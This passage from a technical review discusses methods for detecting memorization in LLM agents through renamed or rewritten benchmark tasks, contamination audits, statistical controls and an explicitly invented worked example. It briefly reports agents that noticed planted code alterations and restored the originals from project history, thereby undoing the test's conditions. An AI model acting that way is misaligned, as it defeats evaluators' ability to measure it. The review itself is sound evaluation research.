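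Let p(a) be the probability that the agent chooses tool a in the neutral interface and p′(a) the probability that it chooses the corresponding tool in the altered one. Training then reduces, besides the ordinary task loss, the divergence

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_{a} p'(a)\,\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)} ,
$$

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the agent chooses the forecast tool, the alert tool and no tool with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the neutral interface, and with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the altered one. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1), or about 0.32. Training then pushes the probabilities in the altered interface toward those in the neutral one.

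The random-layer method of Lee and colleagues required the same response to two versions of an input. Here the agent has to call the same tool by a different name in each version, so the requirement is equivariance. The agent method recovered 10.5 percent of accuracy under new interface changes without lowering accuracy on the unchanged interface. It doesn't address memorized tasks, because both versions contain the same request with the same correct call, apart from the tool's name.

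### The same request in other words

Gupta reworded the request but kept the tools the same. His metamorphic relations compare end states, so an agent asked to book the cheapest flight can search or hold flights in a different order after the rewording and still satisfy them, as long as both runs succeed or both fail.

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old models by now, in two agent designs on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Light rewording of the requests used synonyms, other date formats and a different order of constraints. A stronger version added irrelevant information, paraphrases and corrections partway through the request. Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9 percent) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.1 percent) with the stronger rewording.

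Gupta also made some tools time out, refuse calls or return incomplete data. Like the sticky actions in the Atari tests, these faults largely fail to detect memorization. The reworded requests don't test for memorization either, because Gupta wrote the tasks for the benchmark and the agents had no well-known published solutions to recall. The drop therefore shows sensitivity to wording, though part of it may come from added difficulty, since people might also make more mistakes when a request contains distractions and corrections. The study has no human comparison.

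Checking end states avoids a problem with comparing texts. de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, reworded 19 science problems and measured how similar each answer was to a reference solution. Qwen3-30B was the most stable of seven models, with 79.6 percent of its answers scoring about the same after the rewording. But its average similarity to the reference was only 0.51, lower than the averages for the larger Qwen model and two Hermes models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. A small change in a low score does not show skill, as with the Procgen agents that played poorly on both old and new levels.

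### Rewritten code around the same bug

The most common tests of coding agents come from SWE-bench. Each task contains a real bug report from a public software project, the project's code at the time, and tests that a fix has to pass. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that people have checked, and SWE-bench Pro has 731 further tasks. The programmers' original fix, called the gold patch, is also public.

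In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 28 tasks from Verified and 26 from Pro and rewrote the surrounding code in ways that don't change its behavior. Their 14 transformations include swapping the branches of a condition, rewriting loops, reordering sums, renaming local variables and adding code that never runs. Two plant decoys, such as an unused method whose name appears in the bug report, so that a search for the name also finds the decoy. The researchers applied each transformation at every possible place in three large projects, and none of the nearly 43,000 test results changed.

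For each variant of a task, a program picked three of the 14 transformations at random. It always applied them to the files that the gold patch changes, wherever they fit, and to a random selection of others. The researchers ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants. Running it once per variant is the best use of a fixed number of runs. Write σ² for the variance in difficulty between variants, ν for the average variance between runs on the same variant, R for the total number of runs and K for the runs per variant. The variance of the estimated success rate is

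$$
\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}.
$$

With 20 runs in total (R = 20), a between-variant variance of σ² = 0.04 and a within-variant variance of ν = 0.16, one run on each of 20 variants gives a standard error of 0.10. Five runs on each of four variants give 0.13, because repeated runs on the same variant don't average out the differences between variants.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 or Qwen 3.6-27B. Each model ran in two *scaffolds* (the programs that supply its tools and manage its text), the simple mini-SWE agent and OpenCode, in which the main agent can hand parts of the work to helper agents. With two benchmarks, this makes 16 configurations. The table shows averages over the four models.

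| Scaffold and benchmark | Solved with original code (%) | Average drop after rewriting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent, Verified | 89.05 | 1.34 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 81.20 | 1.88 |
| mini-SWE agent, Pro | 76.35 | 1.88 |
| OpenCode, Pro | 79.33 | 3.65 |

Success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and in 6 of them the drop was larger than chance would readily explain. On both benchmarks, success fell less with the simpler scaffold, although agents using it solved more of the original tasks only on Verified.

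The ranking of the models by robustness changed with the scaffold. On Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the least of the four models, but 5.5 points in OpenCode, the most. MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE agent and only 0.5 in OpenCode. On Pro, Opus lost 6.7 points in mini-SWE agent, the largest drop in the study, but lost the least of the four in OpenCode. A tester who reports that a model is robust therefore has to name the scaffold and the tasks.

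Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Three tasks account for about two-thirds of Opus's loss of 6.7 points, and on one Verified task MiniMax did 55 points better in OpenCode after the rewriting. A different selection of tasks could therefore produce a different ranking. With 20 runs per condition, a difference on a single task has to reach about 25 points to stand out from chance. The models also faced different decoys, because each model chose the keywords for its own decoys from the bug report.

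Even successful runs on Verified cost 4.0 to 22.9 percent more after the rewriting. Mahmud and colleagues also read 20 runs to see how the changes affected the agents. In one, Opus searched for a keyword from the bug report and found mostly decoys. In another, Kimi wrongly attributed a failing test to a piece of text that the rewriting had split in two, and submitted its faulty repair. MiniMax once noticed the strange code, found the rewriting in the project's history and undid it before starting on the bug.

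The design resembles the test that gave one familiar CoinRun level new backgrounds. Files, classes and functions keep their names, so an agent that remembers the gold patch can still find the right function and adapt the repair. The small drops are therefore weak evidence against memorization. The researchers also chose only tasks that Opus 4.5 had solved before, which ensures that the tasks are solvable but may favor those it remembers. The study has no newer tasks for comparison.

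### Renaming across a whole project

In a master's thesis at TU Delft, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) also renamed classes, methods and fields. The renaming program changed about 900 names per task to plausible alternatives that another language model suggested, and applied the same changes to the tests and the task description. It kept names that outside software may depend on, such as those of public methods that nothing in the project uses. A second version also restructured conditions and loops, and a third also reordered the methods within each class.

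Drăgoi used 25 tasks from two Java projects and ran each version ten times with each of two agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and Codex (running GPT-5.1-codex). Claude Code's average score rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points on the altered versions, and Codex's changed by −0.3 to +1.3 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. Scores varied more between repeated runs on the same version of a task, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex.

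Finding no difference could also mean that the experiment was too small to detect one. Drăgoi therefore tested, task by task, whether the scores on the altered and original versions were within 2.5 points of each other. He could confirm this for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. The results for the other tasks were inconclusive.

The score is the percentage of tests that pass, and most tasks have between 100 and 400 tests. If a task has 200 tests and 5 of them concern the bug, an agent that compiles the project but repairs nothing scores 97.5. If renaming made the repair fail in an additional 10 percent of runs, the average would drop by only 0.25 points. Among runs that compiled, Drăgoi's averages stayed within 0.3 points of the original, so they could hide a real drop in successful repairs.

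Drăgoi attributes the robustness to the agents' tools, which let them read the renamed code, run the tests and correct their mistakes. Both agents searched more and read about 15 percent more lines on the most heavily altered version, although these increases were at most weakly significant. Models without tools seem more fragile. Drăgoi cites a study by de Koning and colleagues in which seven models repaired fewer bugs after similar changes, with losses from 4.1 percent for GPT-4o to 16.0 percent for Llama 3.1. The losses correlated strongly with how familiar the original code was to the model, which suggests memorization. In another study he cites, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska asked models to predict a program's output, and accuracy dropped by up to 70 percent for Gemini 3.

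These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the tools, because the models, tasks and programs differ as well. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) uses a design that could. It plants single-line faults in programs that solve public programming exercises, then rewrites the programs without changing their behavior. Agents look for the fault in both versions without debugging tools, with optional tools, or with encouragement to use them. If tools make agents less sensitive to rewriting, the performance gap between the two versions should shrink when agents have them.

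Drăgoi's renaming is more like relabeling than recoloring, because the agent has to use the new names in its commands and code. It meets the conditions for a fair test, since the agent can read the new names in the files and the task description. However, the program renamed only the files that the gold patch changes and those within two steps of them, so an agent could still recognize the project from the remaining code. The study again included no tasks that the models couldn't have seen.

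### Tasks that models have already seen

If an agent's score doesn't drop after renaming, the agent may have no memory of the task, or the renaming may have left the useful part of its memory intact. It helps to know whether the model saw the task in training. An audit of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI published in February 2026 found that frontier models had seen some of its problems in training. Zheng, Lin and colleagues quote one case from OpenAI's post, in which Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the task text and the gold patch when given only the identifier `django__django-11099`.

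The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4 percent of them reject correct solutions. An agent may therefore fail such a problem despite solving it correctly, or pass because it remembered the particular form of the gold patch. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified because of the contamination. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it checked three versions of the benchmark for signs of memorization and left the problems it flagged out of its headline numbers.

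Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how common such memories are. They gave each model a task's identifier and a small part of the bug report, without access to the code, and then revealed the rest piece by piece. After each step, human experts checked whether the model had produced details of the task that it couldn't have taken from the prompt. For each model, they found such details in more than 65 percent of the tasks. In more than 18 percent, the model recalled parts of the gold patch or its tests.

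The second number is stronger evidence of memorized solutions, because the first includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function. Someone who knows the project well could often guess these from the bug report without having seen the repair.

### Old and new tasks under the same disguise

Chen and colleagues then combined renaming with tasks too new for the models to have seen. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, rewords the bug report, renames files and identifiers, reorders the definitions within each file, and rewrites the code near the bug while keeping the bug. A translator between the agent and the project handles the renaming. When the agent asks for `LedgerSuite`, the translator fetches the class actually named `QuerySet`, and it translates the agent's edits back before the tests run.

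The models tested were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On SWE-bench Verified, all four changes together lowered the success rate by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model. The renaming caused the largest drop of the four. The agents also took more steps, and spent 81.6 to 83.6 percent of the extra steps exploring the project.

The changes also made the agents work longer on SWE-rebench bug reports that were newer than the models, but didn't lower their success rate there. If the new names had simply made the tasks much harder, success should have dropped on these tasks too. This comparison is like recoloring both the training levels and the held-out levels of a game. An agent whose score drops much more on the training levels probably relied on something it had memorized about them.

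Of the studies of renaming and rewriting, this one provides the most direct evidence that coding agents benefit from having seen their tasks, but it leaves two explanations open. The model may have memorized the repair, or it may be familiar with the famous projects in SWE-bench Verified and lose that advantage when the names change. The newer tasks separate these explanations only if they come from equally familiar projects. The comparison also depends on how many tasks the agents solved originally. If agents solve 70 percent of tasks, losing a tenth of their successes lowers the score by 7 percentage points, but at 30 percent the same proportional loss lowers it by only 3 and is easier to miss.

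The new names may mislead an agent as well as hide familiar words. `QuerySet` describes a set of database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. The reworded bug reports also leave out identifiers that the system classified as unnecessary, and some of these may have helped agents find the right file. The newer tasks control for both effects if the disguise is equally misleading there.

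The drops are larger than those Mahmud and colleagues found when they renamed only local variables. This would be expected if models' memories of a project are tied to the names of its files and functions. But the two studies used different models, tasks and scaffolds, and the other three changes in SchrodingerRepo also contributed to the drop.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents answered questions about a project instead of repairing it. Answer quality fell by up to 4.64 points, and agents needed 18 to 43 percent more steps. The researchers didn't compare these questions with newer ones, so the drop could come from memory, misleading names or both.

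*SWE Atlas*, a newer benchmark built on public projects, checks directly for copied repairs by measuring how closely agents' successful patches match the published repairs (the gold patches). If the agents had reproduced those repairs, many of their patches would be nearly identical to them, but the paper found no such cluster. This is evidence against word-for-word copying, but an agent could still remember which file to change and what was wrong, then write its own repair. The paper acknowledges that its check doesn't rule out contamination.

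### An interface that nobody has seen

A test result on a completely new interface is harder to interpret than one on a new bug report, because the agent may lack information that skill cannot replace. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) tested seven models in five scaffolds on tasks that required an unfamiliar programming interface. No model completed a task when the necessary facts appeared neither in its training nor in the text it could read. The models succeeded again when the prompt included the facts.

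The models knew facts about the well-known interface, as does any programmer who uses it without the manual. An evaluator who compared only that interface with a new one might take the difference in results as proof of memorization, though the models had memorized the old interface only in this sense. A fair test has to give the agent the manual for the new interface or let it find out how the interface works.

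### Unseen games and the effect of the scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of interactive games for testing AI systems on tasks they haven't met before. The agent has to discover how each game works by playing it, which makes the test similar to held-out levels in Procgen, except that the games themselves are new. People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

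In September 2026 the foundation reported two scores on the same day for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard scaffold that the foundation uses to compare models from every provider. It scored 99.9 percent in another scaffold that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's text.

The gap of 37 points between two scores of one model plausibly arises because an agent learns a new game from its own attempts, and the scaffold determines which of these remain in the text it reads. If the scaffold drops an early discovery, the agent may have to make it again, like the memoryless agent in front of the two buttons. Memorized games can't explain the gap, since both scores come from the same model.

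Coding agents show a similar effect from a smaller change. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two settings of one scaffold on three coding benchmarks, using the same model throughout. One setting gave the model its full history in order. The other shortened old tool results as the context window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Switching settings was enough to change how many tasks the agent solved.

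If the test games have stayed secret, neither score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on recalling a published solution to them. But developers can train on similar games, and a high score then shows that the agent generalizes to games from the same designers, not to every unfamiliar environment. Researchers comparing familiar and new tasks also have to use the same scaffold for both, because changing the scaffold can move the score more than any renaming did in the coding studies.

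## Separating memorization from other causes of a drop in success

A drop in an agent's success after a renaming has at least five possible explanations. Chance may have turned some successes into failures. The renaming may have broken the project, or left it solvable but harder. The new names may tell the agent less than the old ones did. Or the old names may have triggered the agent's recall of published solutions. A tester can argue for memorization only after checking the other explanations, each of which needs a different control.

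| Cause of the drop | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Run the unchanged task again | The rerun differs from the first run about as much as the altered version does |
| Broken or unsolvable variant | Translate a known solution into the altered version and replay it | The translated solution fails |
| Harder variant | Give both versions to people or to a simple script | They also do worse on the altered version |
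| Lost meaning | Compare natural new names with meaningless strings | Success falls mainly with the meaningless strings |
| Memorization | Make the same change to tasks that were never published | Success falls more on the published tasks |

### How language-model agents differ from game-playing agents

Without a list of the tasks a model trained on, a tester can't compute the generalization gap that Irpan and Song define. Comparing public tasks, which the model may have seen, with tasks newer than the model doesn't measure this gap, because the newer tasks may be harder. For example, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3 percent of 110 newer bug reports, and a difference in difficulty could explain some of that drop. Comparing each task with an altered copy of itself avoids this problem.

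A game-playing agent has to discover swapped buttons by pressing them, but a tester can tell a language-model agent in its instructions that the action names have changed. If success then recovers, the agent had lacked information, and the earlier drop was not evidence of memorization. However, a glossary that pairs each new name with its old one also lets the agent use whatever it memorized about the task under the old names. It is safer to warn the agent that the names are new and point it to the descriptions.

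Language-model agents also adapt during an episode, so a renaming can slow them down without making them fail. Chen and colleagues tested an agent on a task from Django, a framework for building websites. It took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, and submitted the same repair both times. A step limit can turn such a delay into a failure. Chen and colleagues stopped runs after 250 steps, and the average for DeepSeek-v4-Flash rose from 46 to 100 steps under the disguise. Some of its new failures may have been runs that reached the limit, so a tester should count those separately.

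An agent may also undo the change. Mahmud and colleagues found that when a project contained too many decoys, agents often noticed the alterations and restored the original. The researchers therefore limited each type of decoy to ten files. Deleting the project's version history before the run would make restoring the original harder.

### Run-to-run variation

A language model usually draws each next word at random from several likely ones, so two runs of an unchanged task can end differently. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 test cases, with nothing changed between runs. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in only some runs. Its overall quality score varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100. A metamorphic test compares results case by case, so it is affected by variation that the overall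 score does not show.

An agent's average success rate over a whole benchmark also varies from one run to another, by 2.2 to 6.0 points in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on 60,000 agent runs. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to always pick the most likely next word. Many of the drops that Mahmud and colleagues measured are no larger than this variation, and they could detect some of them only because they ran each task 20 times per condition.

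Chance causes particular trouble for metamorphic relations in their classical form, which require both runs to succeed or both to fail. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p in each run, independently, the probability that two runs disagree is

$$
2p(1-p).
$$

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability 0.8, two independent runs will have different outcomes with probability 0.32. A relation that requires the same outcome in both runs would therefore be violated in about a third of such tasks even if the tester had changed nothing. For agents, the relation has to compare success rates, and the tester needs to know how often two unchanged runs disagree as a baseline.

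Statistical tests can also leave out this baseline. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent's results under altered prompts are perfectly consistent. An agent that passes 9 of 10 identical runs already fails that test, so a failure doesn't show that the alteration had any effect. The paper's test for sequences of actions is better suited to finding a cause because it compares altered runs with several unaltered ones.

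The rerun should use the same model version, scaffold and step limit as the runs on the altered version. Alternating between the two conditions also helps, because if the provider updates the model partway through, the update will affect both.

### Broken variants and false alarms

If a task has a published repair, the tester can use it to check whether the altered copy has a solution, which rerunning the original task can't show. In the `billing` project, she first runs the tests on the renamed copy. The tests for the rounding bug should fail, and those that passed before the renaming should still pass. Chen and colleagues required this of their reordered and rewritten projects. She then replaces `billing` with `ledger` in the published repair, applies it to the copy and runs the tests again. If any test that passes with the original repair now fails, the renaming probably missed a reference.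 She should fix the copy or remove the task from both sides of the comparison.

The tester should also apply the published repair to the renamed project without translating it into the new names. If it still works, an agent could paste it from memory and pass, so the renaming can't detect word-for-word recall. This can happen if the renaming missed the lines that the repair touches, or if a program between the agent and the project accepts old names as well as new ones.

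Some researchers already run such checks. Raj and colleagues renamed common variables and functions in SWE-bench projects and automatically rewrote the reference solutions to match. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a test of a system that looks for security flaws in software. The researchers renamed functions and moved files, then accepted an altered project only if it started, passed a quick check and the known attack had the same result as on the original. Mahmud and colleagues instead tested each of their 14 transformations separately and inferred that combinations were safe. The inference is reasonable, but replaying a solution on every variant would also catch mistakes that their three test suites missed.

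Published false-alarm rates suggest that the effort is worthwhile. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 metamorphic relations to three language models on tasks such as answering questions about a text. The models violated the relations in 18 percent of about 560,000 tests. The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and found that only about 62 percent were real faults. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing tool, the share of false alarms ranged from 0 to 70 percent depending on the relation and the task. In 15 earlier studies that Cho and colleagues list, it ranged from 0 to 57 percent.

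The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. Under one relation, for example, a spelling mistake should not change the answer, but the program turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made a question about the capital of Chile unreadable. Others came from comparing the outputs. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related could correctly answer "son" or "successor", and the comparison treated these as different.

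The models in that experiment are old now, but the share of false alarms was similar for all three, so it probably depends more on the relations than on the models. The rates don't carry over directly to software agents. Running a project's tests to check its final state avoids most of the problems with comparing outputs, but the changes to the input can still be faulty, especially when a renaming touches hundreds of names.

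Rerunning failed tests doesn't remove these false alarms either. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test nine more times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 46 percent of those caused by a faulty input change failed all ten times, compared with 21 percent of those caused by real faults. A tester who trusts only consistent failures will therefore keep a larger share of the false alarms than of the real faults.

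### Tasks without a known solution

A tester can translate a solution only if someone has already solved the original task. For newly generated tasks, the tester needs another way to tell an agent's error from an impossible task. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for this purpose called AIProbe. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse robot keeps failing to deliver packages, either because its policy is flawed or because a pallet is blocking every route.

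AIProbe first generates environments by varying a list of settings, which in a grid with lava are the size of the grid and the number of lava tiles. It divides the range of each setting into equal intervals and samples from each interval, so that the environments cover the whole range. It then draws starting and goal states for each environment. A search program tries actions in the simulator to find a sequence that reaches the goal, without using the agent's policy or its model of the environment. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the search finds a safe plan and to the environment if it finds none.

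AIProbe's conclusion that the agent is at fault is more reliable, since a working plan proves that the task is solvable. The search has a limited depth, so it may miss a long solution, and AIProbe would then wrongly attribute the failure to the environment. Mehta and colleagues report that AIProbe found more errors than earlier methods in five simulated domains. It doesn't identify which part of the agent's training caused an error, so memorization is only one possible cause even when the agent is at fault.

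A software project has far too many possible edits for such a search. But testers can still use the method's central idea, a second solver that shares none of the agent's weaknesses. This solver can be a programmer who solves a sample of the new tasks, or a script if the tester wrote the task together with its solution.

### Variants that are solvable but harder

Replaying a solution shows that the task can be solved, but not that the agent could solve it as easily as before. For example, the bug report for `ledger` may no longer mention the function that contains the fault. A script that applies the correct repair would still pass, because it doesn't need that hint.

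People can serve as a control here, as they did for the altered Atari games. A tester could give programmers who don't know the project either the original or the renamed version of each task and compare how often they succeed and how long they take. Each programmer should see only one version of a task, since solving it would teach them the answer to the other. If the renamed version is no harder for them, added difficulty is unlikely to explain the agent's drop. But renaming can affect people and models differently. For instance, long random identifiers may slow down a person and cause a model to make copying errors.

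A simple script, such as one that ranks a project's files by how many words they share with the bug report, costs less and can run on every variant. The script has no memory of the project, so if a change moves the faulty file from second to fortieth place, it has made the project harder to search. The decoys planted by Mahmud and colleagues would probably have this effect. A consistent renaming that also covers the bug report should leave the ranking almost unchanged.

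Varying the strength of a change can also help separate these causes. Raj and colleagues added increasing amounts of unused code to projects from SWE-bench Verified. The agent did about as well with the largest amount as with the smallest, and better with the middle amount. If unused code had made the tasks steadily harder, success should have fallen at each step. The researchers suspect that the agent ignored it.

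An altered task can also require a skill that the original didn't. Raj and colleagues had agents write function calls in XML instead of JSON, two common ways of structuring data as text. The success rate of an agent using Kimi-K2 fell to 0.1 percent. The model produced XML with missing brackets and mismatched tags, while identical calls succeeded in JSON. The drop reflects a weakness in writing XML and is no evidence that the model had memorized the tasks.

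### Names that lose their meaning

Programmers choose names to describe what the code does, so replacing them can remove information even if the new names are consistent. To measure this effect, a tester can prepare two altered copies of each project. In one, she renames `round_total` to something natural with the same meaning, such as `round_sum`, and in the other to something meaningless, such as `fn_27`. The familiar name is missing from both copies, but its meaning is lost only in the second.

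Suppose an agent solves 80 percent of the original tasks, 79 percent with new natural names and 60 percent with meaningless names. The agent evidently uses what names mean, and the original names gave it no measurable advantage. If the results are instead 80, 66 and 64 percent, most of the drop occurs when the original names are replaced with natural ones. This would fit memorization, but also a poor choice of new names.

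A natural-sounding replacement name can still be misleading, as `LedgerSuite` is for `QuerySet`. The replacements can be checked on unpublished projects, where the model has seen neither the original names nor the new ones. Any difference in success between the two versions then shows how much worse the new names describe the code.

Chen and colleagues used only natural-looking replacements, so their experiment can't separate lost meaning from lost familiarity in this way. They also applied each of their four changes separately to three of the models. Renaming alone lowered success by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug report lowered it by 2.0 points for one model and not at all for the other two. The drop from renaming may therefore reflect the loss of both familiar names and helpful ones.

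Raj and colleagues object that random renaming doesn't resemble anything an agent meets in practice. This is a good reason not to use it to predict how reliably an agent will work for a company, but it is useful for finding the cause of a drop in success because it removes meaning so completely.

### Tasks that were never published

The remaining control is to make the same change to tasks the model can't have seen, such as bug reports newer than its training data or bugs in a private project. If renaming lowers success more on public tasks than on these, memorization might explain the extra drop.

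The published evidence that the disguise lowers success more on public tasks than on newer ones is weaker than it first appears. Chen and colleagues tested only GPT-5.4-mini on newer tasks, and it solved 19 of the 110 (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise. On the public tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced this model's success rate by 24 percent, from 46.8 to 35.6 percent. The same proportional drop on the newer tasks would have been only four or five tasks, which random variation could mask. The equal totals are therefore compatible with no effect and with one as large as on the public tasks.

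The number of steps is more informative because it varies even among failed runs. The disguise raised the model's average number of steps by 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified but by 8 percent on the newer tasks. The disguise itself seems to add little work, while losing familiar names adds much more. But the two sets also differ in difficulty and in their projects, and an agent that gives up early on hard tasks has less chance to take extra steps.

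The largest drop in that study, 14.4 points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, comes from 300 tasks that the researchers selected for showing the strongest signs of leaked data. If the model had memorized these tasks, we would expect a large drop. But the study reports no result for this model on the other 200 tasks, so the size of the drop can't be attributed to the leak. Comparing tasks that a model can recall with tasks that it can't would be a useful second control if both groups were about equally hard.

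Unpublished tasks should match the public ones in programming language, project size and original success rate. The tester should also cut off the agent's internet access for both sets. Otherwise the agent might find a published repair online, and the result would look the same as recall.

### Why one altered copy is not enough

A tester who makes one renamed copy of each task tries only one of the many ways to rename it. Suppose an agent can repair the `billing` project under 15 of 20 possible sets of names. If the tester picks one of the other five, the agent will fail however often she reruns that copy. Drawing a new set of names for each run avoids this, and Mahmud and colleagues showed that it is also the most efficient use of a fixed number of runs.

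A similar problem arises if all tasks from one project share the same new names. An unlucky name for a central class then hurts all of them together, and the tasks provide less evidence than their number suggests. With m tasks per project and a correlation ρ between their results, the variance of the average is larger than for independent tasks by a factor of

$$
1 + (m-1)\rho .
$$

With 10 tasks per project and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance increases by a factor of 1.9. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by generating three disguised versions of every task and usually using different names for different tasks from the same project.

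The opposite mistake is to make many copies of a task and count it as failed if the agent fails on any of them. An agent that succeeds in 95 percent of runs, regardless of the names used, has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, chance of failing at least one of ten copies. Searching for the worst variant helps find faults, but a test for memorization should average success over variants that the tester chose without looking at the results.

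Mahmud and colleagues compared original and altered versions of tasks across 432 task-agent combinations, and in 14 of them the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero. If altering the code had no effect anywhere, up to about 5 percent of the intervals, or 22, could still exclude zero by chance. The 14 combinations are therefore a place to start reading the agents' runs, but they don't establish that the agents are fragile on those tasks.

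### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A tester runs an agent on 100 public tasks, and it solves 80. She renames the files, classes and functions in each project, using different names for each task, and the agent then solves 68. To see how much of the drop could be chance, she reruns it on the unchanged tasks, and it solves 78. She then does the same kind of renaming on 100 unpublished tasks, where the number solved falls from 74 to 66.

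| Comparison | Solved first | Solved second | Solved only first | Solved only second | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks, unchanged rerun | 80 | 78 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Public tasks, renamed | 80 | 68 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| Unpublished tasks, renamed | 74 | 66 | 15 | 7 | 8 |

Only the tasks whose result changed carry information about the direction of the effect. On the public tasks, renaming changed 24 results, 18 for the worse and 6 for the better. If renaming had no effect, each of these would have been equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The *sign test* computes the probability that 24 tosses come out at least as unevenly as 18 to 6:

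$$
p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{6}\binom{24}{i}\frac{1}{2^{24}} = \frac{2 \times 190{,}051}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 0.023 .
$$

Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. For the unchanged rerun, with 9 changes in one direction and 7 in the other, the same calculation gives about 0.80, so chance could easily explain that difference. Under a classical metamorphic relation, those 16 changes would still count as faults even though nothing was renamed, compared with 24 faults after renaming.

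A tester who looks only at the 80 tasks that the agent solved the first time will exaggerate the effect of the renaming. The agent solves 62 of them after the renaming, 18 fewer, but it solves only 71 in the unchanged rerun. Half of the drop therefore comes from selecting tasks that the agent may have solved by luck the first time.

She first has to replay the translated solutions. Suppose she finds that 7 of the 18 tasks lost after the renaming had broken variants, a share close to the rate of false alarms that Cho and colleagues found for language tasks. That would leave 11 tasks that changed from success to failure and 6 that changed from failure to success. The p-value would rise to about 0.33, and she would no longer have evidence that renaming lowers success. For the rest of the example, we assume that all the solutions replayed correctly.

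On the unpublished tasks, the sign test for 15 and 7 gives p ≈ 0.13. This doesn't mean that renaming had no effect there, so it doesn't establish that the agent memorized the public tasks. The drop on the unpublished tasks was 8 points, two-thirds as large as on the public ones. To test for memorization, the tester has to compare the two drops directly.

The excess on public tasks is 12 − 8 = 4 points. To find its standard error, count each task as 1 if the agent solved it only before the renaming, −1 if it solved it only afterward, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the drop. On the public tasks, the average is 0.12 and the average of the squares is 0.24, so the variance per task is 0.24 − 0.12² = 0.2256. On the unpublished tasks, it is 0.22 − 0.08² = 0.2136. With 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of the excess is

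$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.2256}{100} + \frac{0.2136}{100}} = \sqrt{0.004392} \approx 0.066 ,
$$

or 6.6 points. An approximate 95 percent interval runs from 9 points below zero to 17 above. The result is compatible with no memorization at all and also with memorization causing the entire drop of 12 points. The tester has shown that renaming lowers success on the public tasks, but not that memorization is the reason.

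To bring the standard error down to 2 points, she needs n tasks in each set such that

$$
\frac{0.2256 + 0.2136}{n} = 0.02^2, \qquad n = \frac{0.4392}{0.0004} = 1{,}098 ,
$$

or about 1,100. Even then, if the true excess is 4 points, the measured one will be large enough to exclude zero in only about half of such experiments. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 2,150 tasks per set.

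She can use fewer tasks if she runs each one more often. In the unchanged rerun, 16 of 100 results changed, so chance accounts for about 0.16 of the 0.2256 variance per task. The remaining 0.066 or so comes from real differences in how much the renaming affects each task. With five runs of each version, the chance part falls to 0.16/5 = 0.032. If results on the unpublished tasks vary as much by chance, the variance per task becomes about 0.098 for the published tasks and 0.086 for the unpublished ones, and roughly 460 tasks per set give a standard error of 2 points. This takes 4,600 runs per set instead of 2,200, but new tasks are usually harder to obtain than additional runs. Drawing new names for each run may reduce the number of tasks slightly more.

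The same arithmetic applies to published results. The *AgentXploit* test has 60 pairs of runs, in which the system succeeded 43 times before the alterations and 41 times after, with four successes only before and two only after. The paper interprets the small drop of 3.4 points (3.3 before rounding) as a sign that the system depends little on names and file locations. The standard error is about 4 points if the pairs are independent, but they come from only 20 tasks with three runs each, so they are less informative than 60 independent pairs would be. The result is compatible with a real drop of 10 points.

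The 110 newer tasks that Chen and colleagues used are also too few to detect a modest excess. A standard error of 2 points would require about ten collections of that size with one run per version, or about four with five runs.
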